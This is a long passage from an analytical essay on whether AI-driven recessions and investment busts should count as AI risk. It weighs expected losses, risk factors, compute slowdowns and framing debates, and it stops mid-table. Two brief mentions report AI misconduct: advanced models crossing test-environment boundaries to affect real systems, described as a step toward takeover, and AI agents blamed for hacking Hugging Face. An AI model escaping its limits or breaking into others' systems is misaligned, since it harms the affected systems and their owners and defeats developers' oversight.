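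Counting future people fully can strengthen the case for including downturns if the damage lasts long enough for them to inherit it. If a crisis lowered world output by $5 trillion a year for all 1,000 years, its expected loss would be $250 trillion. Extinction would need a probability of about 0.23% to match that, which is higher than when only people alive now counted. But Cerra and Saxena followed economies for only ten years, and a crash in 2028 is unlikely to still make people poorer in 2900.

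Most harms that fall under AI risk in the narrow sense are far less severe than extinction. At $1 million a life, an AI-assisted attack that killed 100,000 people would cost $100 billion, a twentieth of the assumed recession. Even at the American value of $13 million, it would cost less than the recession. On these figures, a ministry that set aside extinction as too speculative would have no reason to put every direct AI harm ahead of every economic one.

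## How an economic crash would affect other AI dangers

The figures so far cover only a downturn's direct harm. A crash could also make an AI catastrophe more or less likely, for example by leaving AI companies with less money for new models or safety research. This suggests a middle position, that people who work on AI risk should study recessions as a risk factor but not count them as AI catastrophes in themselves.

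### How to measure a risk factor

An existential risk factor is anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor is anything that decreases it, according to the EA Forum's *existential risk factor*. The philosopher Toby Ord set out the idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020). In an interview about the book, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he explained that a factor can be measured by imagining a button that guarantees, for example, that no great powers will go to war this century, and asking how much pressing it would reduce total existential risk.

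Ord put the total existential risk for the century at one in six and thought that removing the threat of war between great powers would eliminate about a tenth of it. That tenth is a risk of one in 60, far more than the risk from asteroids. Someone who works on peace between China and America may therefore do more for humanity's survival than someone who tracks asteroids.

The same test can be applied to an AI-led recession. The earlier estimates assumed a 25% chance of one within ten years. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI over that period is 1% without such a recession and 1.1% with one. (Ord guessed that the strain of climate change on governments might raise the largest risks by about a tenth.) The overall chance is then 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 1.1%, or 1.025%. Preventing the recession would lower it by 0.025 percentage points, or one chance in 4,000. At $1 million a life, that reduction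 is worth about $2 trillion, four times the recession's direct expected loss of $0.5 trillion.

But if a recession would lower the chance of extinction to 0.9%, preventing it would raise that chance by the same 0.025 percentage points. The recession would then be a security factor, and its indirect benefit would outweigh the lost output. So the first step is to determine whether a recession would raise or lower the risk, which is not obvious. Ord's book lists global economic stagnation among the likely risk factors, but stagnation could also slow the development of dangerous technology.

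Ord is sceptical of scenarios in which two rare disasters combine, because two independent events that each have a one-in-100 chance have only a one-in-10,000 chance of both happening. This objection mostly does not apply to recessions, because they are common. But their frequency also means that preventing an AI-led recession would achieve less than the calculation suggests, since another kind of recession might happen anyway and have some of the same effects.

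He also called the idea of a risk factor dangerous. Almost anything that matters to society affects existential risk a little, so people could use the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to work on.

### How far less money would slow AI

A crash would most obviously reduce danger by slowing AI development, which would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI. AI companies have a lot of spending to cut. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

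*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how AI progress would change if computing power grew more slowly. It measures progress by the length of software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, its growth rate is proportional to that of computing power. More computing power allows larger training runs and lets researchers test more ideas for better algorithms. If computing power grew at half its former rate, task length would double about every 14 months.

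Applying the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows after about 2028, moves the projected arrival of AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. A bust could slow the growth of computing power more sharply than in that forecast.

As a check, Whitfill and his colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Task length rose with computing power roughly as they expected, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and they did not consider the result decisive. The forecast also assumes that a shortage of computing power, not of researchers, limits the discovery of algorithms, which excludes the possibility of an AI rapidly improving itself on the chips it already has.

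Anthropic's figures from December 2026 cast doubt on this assumption. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that better algorithms were the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that progress could speed up even without much larger training runs as AI takes on more of the research.

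That does not make money unimportant. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If a company halves its research computing power and keeps all its researchers, progress slows by about 27%. If it also halves its number of researchers, progress slows by 50%. But if AI doubles research labour while computing power halves, progress is about 7% faster than before.

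AI was already adding a lot of research labour in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, investigated how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic seemed to have passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which includes progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half because Anthropic also had a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. If he is right, a funding drop would slow progress more than METR's estimate implies. AI systems that do research also need chips, so a company short of money might have to choose between running more of these systems and running their experiments.

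The value of some algorithms also becomes clear only in large training runs. Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical technique in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one four times as efficient. If a crash stopped training runs from growing, researchers might never discover some of these gains. Davidson expects this to be only a small obstacle to AI that improves itself.

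A crash would therefore probably slow the leading companies without stopping them. The more of the research AI can do, the smaller the slowdown would be. A crash in 2026 would also have delayed them less than one in 2023.

A crash might even help everyone else catch up. If a data-centre company goes bankrupt, the new owner of its chips will rent them out for anything above the running costs. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour but only $35 million at 50 cents. On the discussion site LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called Anthropic's figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replied that Anthropic had spoken only of most of its models, so the strongest may have needed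 more computation. McCandlish has a related concern about laws such as California's, which apply only above 10^26 operations, and said that Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 since June.

### Using a crash to restrict AI companies

In April 2025 an activist posted *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The activist thought an AI bubble would most likely burst by 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year. In the activist's view, a crash would leave their executives distracted and short of money just as journalists and the public turned against them, and campaigners could then win restrictions that the companies would otherwise block.

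According to the post, AI safety researchers were poorly placed to use this opportunity. Many had taken jobs inside companies and governments, where their influence depended on people believing that AI would soon be powerful. After a crash, people would laugh at that belief. Researchers also had little experience of civil disobedience or of building coalitions with artists, religious groups or privacy campaigners. The activist therefore wanted donors to fund a movement outside the AI safety community.

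The alternative was to wait for a "warning shot", an AI accident frightening enough to change people's minds. The activist thought this was worse because nobody can predict when one will happen, people may die in it, and a model that can cause such an accident is already dangerous. Governments might not act even after an accident like that.

One reader objected that the post contained no plan, and the activist promised one later. Another pointed out that AI companies can cut research spending quickly, whereas data centres need years of use to pay for themselves. A crash would therefore hurt data centre owners most, and cheap computing power might make up for much of what AI companies lost. The activist conceded that this was a solid point, and also worried that researchers with cheap chips and no pressure to release products might invent more efficient kinds of AI.

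Others doubted that the companies would collapse. They argued that Google has plenty of its own money, and that Microsoft and Amazon could rescue OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company did fail, they expected a competitor to buy it for its staff and people to keep using AI. The activist replied that the industry depends on investors believing in future profits, so the failure of one leading company would damage confidence in the rest.

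The post also assumed that disappointing technology would cause the crash. But by late 2026, AI was doing much of the AI research work at Anthropic, and too much debt could cause a bust even while models kept improving. Warnings about powerful AI would sound less foolish after that kind of bust, but the public might also be less angry about wasted money.

A crash could also weaken AI safety campaigners, because their groups depend heavily on a few rich donors, some of whom own shares in AI companies. A group that delayed its campaign until the crash might lose half its budget in the same month.

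Crashes sometimes lead to new laws. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts, within days of WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002. It passed the Dodd–Frank Act on banks and financial markets in 2010. But both laws addressed what had just gone wrong. The dot-com crash led to stricter accounting but not a general American law on internet privacy. After an AI bust, lawmakers would probably start with guarantees, leases and lending by chip suppliers. Campaigners would still have to persuade them to regulate biological weapons or loss of control, while AI companies argued that they could not afford new rules in a recession.

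### How a crash could raise the danger

A company short of money may cut safety research first because that research rarely brings in customers. In March 2023, Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team, which had worked on AI products, as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company. It kept a separate office for responsible AI and was investing heavily in OpenAI at the time. This is some evidence that safety staff are vulnerable when companies cut costs. However, OpenAI closed its superalignment team, which studied how to control very capable AI, in 2024, during the boom. It is conjecture that a bust would cut safety research more deeply than other research.

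Mergers after a crash are much easier to predict than their effects on AI risk. In 2008, JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, and Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch. If AI companies merged in the same way, fewer would be racing each other, and the survivors could more easily agree on safety limits. But a few executives would then control more of this powerful technology, and a flaw in one model would affect more users.

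Rescuing an AI company could give the government a financial interest in a company it regulates. If the government owned shares, a rule that delayed the company's next model would cost taxpayers money. But a rescue can also give the government more influence over the company, as it did with General Motors. The US government began lending to General Motors at the end of 2008 and owned about 60% of it after its bankruptcy. In May 2009, while it depended on government loans, General Motors joined other carmakers in accepting much stricter fuel-economy standards. A government that rescues AI companies could likewise demand safety measures, but it would have to do so before handing over the money.

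Companies might also look for more military work. The Pentagon awarded AI contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that after a bust, companies could turn from chatbots to autonomous weapons and intelligence analysis to survive. It also predicts that China would suffer less, partly because its AI industry has more varied sources of funding. American politicians who saw China catching up might then resist any rule that slowed US companies.

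An economic crash could increase tension between the great powers. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, a forum post by poppinfresh (2022), describes two ways such tension could raise existential risk even without a war. Governments find it harder to cooperate against shared dangers, and they take larger risks to develop new weapons. Tension could also lower the risk, because governments may invest more in defences, and because one mistake is less likely to harm every country if they follow different policies. The writer was too unsure of the overall effect to include it in a numerical model.

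It is unclear from past crises how an AI bust would affect the risk of war. In the early 1930s, governments raised tariffs against each other and trade collapsed. In November 2008, G20 leaders met in Washington and promised to work together against the crisis. An AI bust could lead to either response, so its effect on war is the most speculative part of the case for treating it as a risk factor.

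### When a safety measure causes the crash

A pause in AI development, a strict law or a serious accident could also set off a bust. Investors have paid for future models as well as present ones, and data-centre developers have borrowed expecting demand to keep growing. If a government banned larger models for two years, the developers would still owe the same loan payments. Investors already react to much weaker news, such as the midterm election result of November 2026, which they feared would slow data-centre construction.

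A strict measure would cost the economy more as AI investment grows. Under the Goldman Sachs forecast, a pause that halved AI investment would directly reduce demand by 0.9% of US output in 2026 and 1.4% in 2028, before allowing for imports. Many voters would also lose savings. About 62% of Americans said they owned shares in 2025, and 54% of people with incomes between $30,000 and $80,000 had investment accounts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025).

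Governments have taken expensive safety measures before. Regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing later stopped making the plane for several months, and the US treasury secretary said its troubles could lower American growth in 2020 by half a percentage point. The United States, where Boeing builds the plane, was among the last major countries to ground it, though only by a few days. American regulators said they had been waiting for evidence linking the two crashes, so economic interests may not have caused the delay.

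A pause on training AI models would not necessarily cause a crash if people could keep using existing ones. AI companies would save money on research, and their chips would take longer to become obsolete. Chip makers would lose the most, because their customers would have less reason to replace equipment.

AI companies have discussed slowing down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* mentions that Amodei has called for coordinated pacing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would not pass a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A slowdown after a crash would instead end when investors regained confidence, even if safety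 research had made no progress.

If lenders can survive heavy losses on AI, a government can stop a dangerous model with less economic harm to everyone else. Safety researchers therefore have a reason to care about AI debt even if they don't count recessions as an AI risk.

### Could recessions add up to an existential catastrophe?

Ord treats a recession as something that makes a separate catastrophe more likely. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) suggests that economic damage could be part of the catastrophe itself. She contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI suddenly destroys or disempowers humanity, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

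Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and AI trading systems make markets unstable. AI has also spread false information, mass surveillance and new biological weapons. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that governments are too weak and divided to stop.

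The crash in this story is an intermediate step that spreads the damage from the power grids to the rest of society. It does so much harm because unemployment and distrust have already weakened the economy.

A displacement shock fits the accumulative hypothesis fairly well, since AI systems cause it and it could leave many people poor and angry for years. An investment bust fits less well because Kasirzadeh traces the disruptions to AI systems, whereas a bust can begin with debts and share prices. A bust could still make society less able to cope with a later AI disaster, but so could a recession that has nothing to do with AI.

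The hypothesis also requires each disruption to leave society weaker, and recessions don't always do that. After 2008, regulators made banks hold more capital, so the banking system was better prepared for the next crisis. But government finances got worse, with US federal debt held by the public roughly doubling as a share of output between 2007 and 2012. The Depression of the 1930s did more serious political damage by helping the Nazis to power in Germany. Humanity recovered from the war that followed, but tens of millions of people died in it.

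Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier collapses were not permanent by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies were growing again within about a year. No past recession has come close to an unrecoverable collapse, so this part of her argument depends on AI making future crises different in kind.

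She also answers the objection that nobody could predict how so many small harms would combine, arguing that this is a reason to watch for warning signs. She proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. A central bank could then remain responsible for recessions and tell AI regulators when the economy was becoming too fragile to absorb another shock.

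## Arguments for and against, and how the wider framing is used

AI safety researchers can study recessions as a risk factor without counting them as an AI risk. Some people still want the term "AI risk" to cover recessions, while others think that would make the term useless, and much of their disagreement is about what a category is for.

### Reasons to include downturns

The harm could be very large and might come soon. On the earlier assumptions, a worldwide financial crisis set off by AI would cost $50 trillion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, warns that no insurer can fully protect itself from an AI bust, because even an insurer with no direct exposure to AI holds investments that would lose value. An insurer that covers AI accidents might have to pay large claims just after its investments had fallen, so it has to plan for both together.

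But the size of a harm determines how much effort it deserves, not how it should be classified. An oil shock can also cause a deep recession, and nobody calls that an AI risk. It's also unclear whether a bust would come sooner than an AI takeover. Dario Perkins expects the boom to end in early 2028, within the three years in which Paul Christiano sees a high risk of a takeover.

Another reason is that a narrow term can obscure the harm to people who lose jobs and savings. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) criticize safety researchers for concentrating on harmful content, manipulation and attacks, and giving much less attention to workers. They cite a finding that advertisements for freelance writing and coding work fell by 21% relative to manual work after ChatGPT came out. An incident database might not include this decline, because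 no AI system malfunctioned. *AI Safety* (2024) adds that companies could describe an algorithm as "safe" even if it sets low and unstable wages for gig workers.

Governments, however, count the unemployed, and savers can see what has happened to their pensions. The wider term might add pressure on AI companies to prevent these losses. Even so, Hazra and colleagues' main proposals, such as support for displaced workers and payment for people whose work trains AI models, don't depend on what "AI safety" means. Their paper is also about work and copyright, so it is a much better argument for including a displacement shock than for including an investment bust.

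Finally, competition between AI companies may increase both safety and financial risks. A company that fears falling behind may test its models less and order more chips than it can afford. Hype makes this easier by attracting money. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, thinks apocalyptic predictions are part of the hype and help the industry raise capital.

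Two harms can share a cause without belonging in the same category. Heavy drinking causes both car crashes and liver disease, which police and doctors deal with separately, though both have reason to want people to drink less. Similarly, an early limit on data-centre construction could slow a dangerous AI race and also keep debts down.

### Reasons to leave them out

An investment bust can happen without an AI system doing anything. In 1983 the Washington Public Power Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds it had sold to build two nuclear reactors that it never finished. Bondholders lost money because of nuclear power, but the default involved no radiation, and it would be odd to list it beside Chernobyl.

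In the United States, nuclear regulators require many licence applicants to show that they can pay to build and run a plant, since an owner who is short of money might neglect safety. Someone who favours inclusion could cite this as evidence that nuclear regulators do care about money. But the rule treats a shortage of money as something that makes an accident more likely, which is again the risk-factor position. The nuclear comparison doesn't support excluding displacement shocks, though, in which people lose their work to AI systems.

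Another objection is that central banks already deal with recessions and financial crises. The same reasoning would exclude AI-assisted biological attacks, which almost everyone counts as an AI risk, because health ministries already deal with epidemics. Inclusion should depend instead on whether people who know about AI could add something. For example, they could help a bank supervisor estimate how quickly a new model will make old chips obsolete, but they would have little to say about how much capital a bank should hold.

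The remedies also differ. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) recommends that financial regulators monitor borrowing, market concentration and the links between firms, and that company boards ask when AI spending will pay for itself. None of these measures involves testing a model. But remedies differ within the narrow sense too. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer wants part of a dangerous virus, but this doesn't stop an AI system from deceiving its developers. A stricter version of the argument would be that most remedies for narrow-sense harms involve the people who build or use AI systems, while most remedies for a bust involve lenders and borrowers.

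Another worry is that a term this broad gives little practical guidance. If a government tells a company to reduce its AI risk, the company could pay off a loan and report success without making its models any safer. Supporters of a wide term can answer that "cancer" also covers many diseases with different causes, and doctors manage by identifying which one a patient has. This answer works better for a risk register with clear subheadings than for a newspaper headline or a survey question that mentions only "AI".

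### What a concept of AI safety is for

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) offer a way to choose between a wide and a narrow scope. They use a method called conceptual engineering. They ask what purpose a term should serve and which meaning would serve it best, rather than how people use the term.

They want a concept of AI safety to explain why typical research projects belong to the same field and to help reduce the harms that AI systems cause. They compare three candidates. The "Safety Conception" includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The "Catastrophic Conception" includes only or mainly research on catastrophes from future systems. The "Engineering Conception" includes only research that uses the methods of safety engineering.

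On the first job, they argue that a boundary around catastrophes would split existing research. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. Much research on how models work or how to make them reliable applies to harms of every size. A boundary around engineering would also be too narrow, since philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power uses none of its methods.

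Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a narrow AI safety field would rank some useful projects low before anyone had compared their merits, and would keep some experts out of policy discussions. They also argue that AI companies could talk about safety while resisting rules on the harms they already cause. They therefore want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to share conferences, and AI companies to combine their separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

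The wider framing might draw attention away from catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect that it wouldn't. This answer is reasonable if people can compare the merits, but the earlier comparison of expected losses depended on a probability of extinction that nobody can measure precisely. Without an agreed figure, funders might prefer whatever is easiest to count.

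The Safety Conception explicitly includes economic harms, such as worsening inequality from automation, so a displacement shock qualifies. Whether an investment bust qualifies depends on what "development" covers, as it did under the OECD's definition of an incident. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention environmental damage from training models and harm to the workers who prepare the data, both of which can occur before a model is used. Harm from the borrowing that pays for training could be included on the same grounds.

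Their two jobs give this addition only weak support. Including a bust would make the field harder to explain, because it has more in common with a railway bust than with a model's hate speech. The second job, as they word it, is to reduce harms "caused by AI systems", which can't settle the matter because we don't yet know whether a bust is such a harm. If we asked instead which scope would reduce harm of any kind, the answer would depend on the user. A conference loses little by inviting an economist who studies data-centre debt, but a law that fines companies for failing to assess AI risks needs to specify which risks they can do something about.

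### Whether the dangers rest on opposite assumptions

A risk register that lists both an AI bust and an AI takeover might look inconsistent, because people who fear a bust usually expect AI to disappoint, while people who fear a takeover expect it to become extremely capable.

A risk register can include both catastrophe from advanced AI and a financial crash caused by stalled progress, because it covers what might happen. A farmer can sensibly insure against both drought and flood. Milmo (2026) reports in *‘We could hit a wall’* that Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe from advanced AI, also said that progress might stall and cause a financial crash. He can hold both views because he is unsure how fast AI will improve.

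Both dangers can also occur in the same future. In February 2026 Dario Amodei told the podcaster Patel that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" might be only one or two years away. He was much less sure when it would bring in trillions of dollars. That might take another year or two, or possibly five, but companies have to reserve data centres a year or two in advance. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing a year and its revenue were only $800 billion, he said, there would be "no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

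Fortune (2026) reported the remarks as his explanation for why Anthropic was spending more cautiously than the hyperscalers. That explanation makes his own company look good, but he expected the technology to succeed and still thought that being wrong by a year could ruin a developer.

A company could fail to repay a loan even if its AI models do everything their makers promised. Suppose it borrows $60 billion at the end of 2026 and must repay it at the end of 2029. Ignoring interest, it expects to have $10 billion left after its other costs in 2027, $20 billion in 2028 and $40 billion in 2029, for a total of $70 billion. If customers start using its AI a year later than expected, the company will have only $30 billion by the end of 2029 and won't be able to repay the loan, although another $40 billion will arrive in 2030.

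Lenders are least willing to wait another year when markets are falling and they need the money themselves. The market might also fall for reasons unrelated to how good AI is. A forum discussion, *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change*, mentions export controls on rare earths, and *Is AI a house of cards* mentions a strike that delays essential parts.

AI could even cause a crash by succeeding. The Nightly's *If you thought the global financial crisis was bad* describes a scenario in which professionals lose their jobs to AI and withdraw their savings to pay their mortgages. Index funds then have to sell shares, and the expensive shares of AI companies fall furthest. The selling might be smaller than the article suggests. If ten million households each withdrew $50,000, the withdrawals would total $500 billion, less than 1% of the value of US shares. Prices could fall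 by more than 1% if buyers were scarce, but a financial crisis would probably happen only if funds also had large debts.

So the claim about opposite assumptions is true only as a tendency. Suppose AI has a 40% chance of disappointing over the next five years, and the chance of a bust is 60% if it disappoints and 25% if it succeeds. The overall chance of a bust is then 24% + 15%, or 39%, and more than a third of that comes from futures in which AI succeeds. These figures are invented, but the chance of a bust if AI succeeds would be zero only if success guaranteed that every large borrower got paid on time. Investors have overpriced technologies that did transform the economy, as Weldon noted in his column for the Clark Center Forum.

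The speed of AI adoption also creates a conflict between protecting jobs and avoiding debt problems. Rajan (2026), an economist at Chicago Booth, hopes that AI will spread slowly enough for workers to learn to use it instead of losing their jobs to it. He also asks how AI companies will pay their growing debts. Slow adoption would make those debts harder to pay.

### The bubble as an argument against the apocalypse

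Some writers use the economic danger to argue that people should stop worrying about AI's other dangers. One is Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* (2026), he argues that politicians of all parties have accepted the industry's story that AI is about to transform the world, and that this distracts them from the bubble.

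Scherer's main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of big companies. Sanders published a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years, but his staff got the figure by asking ChatGPT which jobs were vulnerable. Sanders also met Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Scherer says that politicians who accept the premise of rapid transformation end up debating policy on the industry's terms.

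Much of what Scherer says about AI's abilities is out of date. He argues that language models only produce plausible text, that AI agents often amplify their errors, and that AI doesn't make even programmers more productive. For the last point he cites a 2025 METR study in which 16 experienced programmers were 19% slower when they used the AI tools of early 2025. By late 2026, METR had found that AI was greatly accelerating research at Anthropic, much of which is programming. Models still make mistakes, but that no longer supports the conclusion that they can't do valuable or dangerous work.

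He also calls fears of extinction speculative, and in one sense they are, because nobody has observed such an event. But *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have documented advanced models crossing the boundaries of their test environments and affecting real systems. Although these cases don't show that extinction is likely, they show that a model can escape the limits its developers set, which is a step in many accounts of an AI takeover.

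Some of his other claims have held up better. He says AI has not measurably raised productivity across the economy, and RBC's weak productivity figure is consistent with this, though it doesn't prove it. He also points out that companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. But his complaint that policymakers were ignoring the bubble no longer applied to central banks by November 2026, when the boom was a main subject of their reports.

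Scherer's argument about debt doesn't depend on any of these claims. Many data-centre loans fall due within a few years, so a crash becomes more likely even if the AI revolution merely arrives more slowly than markets expect. Amodei believes almost the opposite of Scherer about what AI can do, yet gives much the same warning. The debt argument is a good reason to worry about the bubble. However, if a crash can happen when AI succeeds, the danger of a crash is no reason to dismiss the danger of a takeover, so the argument doesn't support the second half of Scherer's title.

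The same argument was still popular in the autumn. Ball (2026) makes it in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. McNamee (2026), in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, says the industry talked about extinction to make AI seem inevitable and avoid responsibility for the harm it does. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook, thinks the greater danger is to financial stability. Yet he also condemns recent hacks of Australian government agencies and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The article he links to about the Hugging Face hack attributes it to OpenAI's agents. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers is a standard example of AI risk in the narrow sense, so even McNamee doesn't think the bubble is the only real danger.

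Whether AI companies benefit from talk of extinction is a separate question from whether extinction is possible. People can also profit from warnings about a bubble, for example by betting that share prices will fall. In *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, the labour journalist Nolan advises the American left to judge an argument on its merits even if they dislike the people making it. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, an article in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, opposes AI companies without choosing between extinction and other dangers. It holds that AI threatens many kinds of catastrophic harm whether or not it causes extinction.

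### Jobs ahead of banks

Even people who study only economic harm disagree about which kind matters most. In an April 2026 article for Project Syndicate, which interest.co.nz reprinted, Lenny Mendonca and Martin Neil Baily rank job losses above financial risk. Mendonca was an adviser to California's governor, and Baily chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers.

They see a resemblance between the AI industry and the banks before 2008, because a few connected companies matter to everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had about 88% of the market for language models sold to businesses. But they think regulators already know how to manage this kind of risk. After 2008, regulators identified the banks whose failure would do most harm and made them hold enough capital and long-term debt to absorb their own losses. Mendonca and Baily suggest three similar measures for AI:

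- identify the AI, cloud and chip companies on which the financial system depends
- make critical AI suppliers prove that they have backups and that customers could switch to someone else
- test whether banks could survive the failure of a major supplier or many AI models going wrong together

These measures would help if a shared AI supplier stopped working. They would do much less about an investment bust, because none of them limits how much a data-centre developer can borrow or how much an insurer can lend to it. The success of the post-2008 reforms is also mostly evidence about banks, while other investors hold most of the riskier AI debt. So Mendonca and Baily make a fairly good case that a supplier failure is manageable, but they leave out an investment bust, the danger that worried markets most later in the year.

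Their evidence for a larger danger to workers is mixed. They mention that IBM replaced hundreds of human-resources staff and that Shopify told managers to show that AI couldn't do a job before hiring someone, but these examples involve far too few people to affect a whole economy. They also cite a forecast that 39% of workers' core skills will be disrupted by 2030, though a worker whose skills change may keep the same job. They argue more convincingly that governments have a tested plan for a failing bank but nothing as reliable for an accountant whose profession disappears. They recommend retraining but admit that people who retrain for jobs exposed to AI can end up earning much less.

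AI safety organisations have also begun to publish work on this subject. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, published in AI Frontiers, a magazine supported by the Center for AI Safety, discusses weak consumer demand, lower tax revenue and the lasting effect of unemployment on wages. It points to Germany's Kurzarbeit, which subsidises shorter working hours so that companies can avoid layoffs. Germany was the only G7 country to avoid a rise in unemployment during the 2008 crisis.

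### Writers who resist a wider term

Some researchers leave out large economic harms because they want to list only what they can observe. *Astra* (2026), a classification of AI risks in India, has 37 specific classes and links each to an event and a harm. It excludes economy-wide job losses because economists can model them but can't yet verify them in systems already in use. It also excludes existential risks as too speculative for India's current situation. This treats the two sides of the dispute alike, but a list limited to proven risks can't give early warning of others.

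Lawyers have a different concern, which is that the impact on the Union market in the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk could be read as purely economic. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) recommends official guidance that this impact also includes effects on fundamental rights. In the longer term, it recommends removing the reference to the market from the definition. A financial crisis might still count as harm to society.

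Some people who fear extinction resist the wider framing for tactical reasons. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz says critics often attack the weakest danger on a list and ignore the rest. He also thinks worries about AI ethics have made the word "safety" so unpopular with the US government that officials won't listen to warnings about extinction. There is some evidence that British officials want to separate the subjects. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

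Yudkowsky and others now sometimes say "AI notkilleveryoneism" because they think "AI safety" has come to mean too many things. They would probably have to replace "AI risk" as well if it came to include every fall in share prices. Mowshowitz, however, doesn't think the worries themselves compete. He expects people who learn about one danger from AI to become more worried about the others.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

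Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. None of the 10,800 participants took part in more than one experiment.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate harms, and a third read about benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

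The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value accounts for the many tests Hoes and Gilardi ran. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05 before concluding that an effect is real.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
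| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

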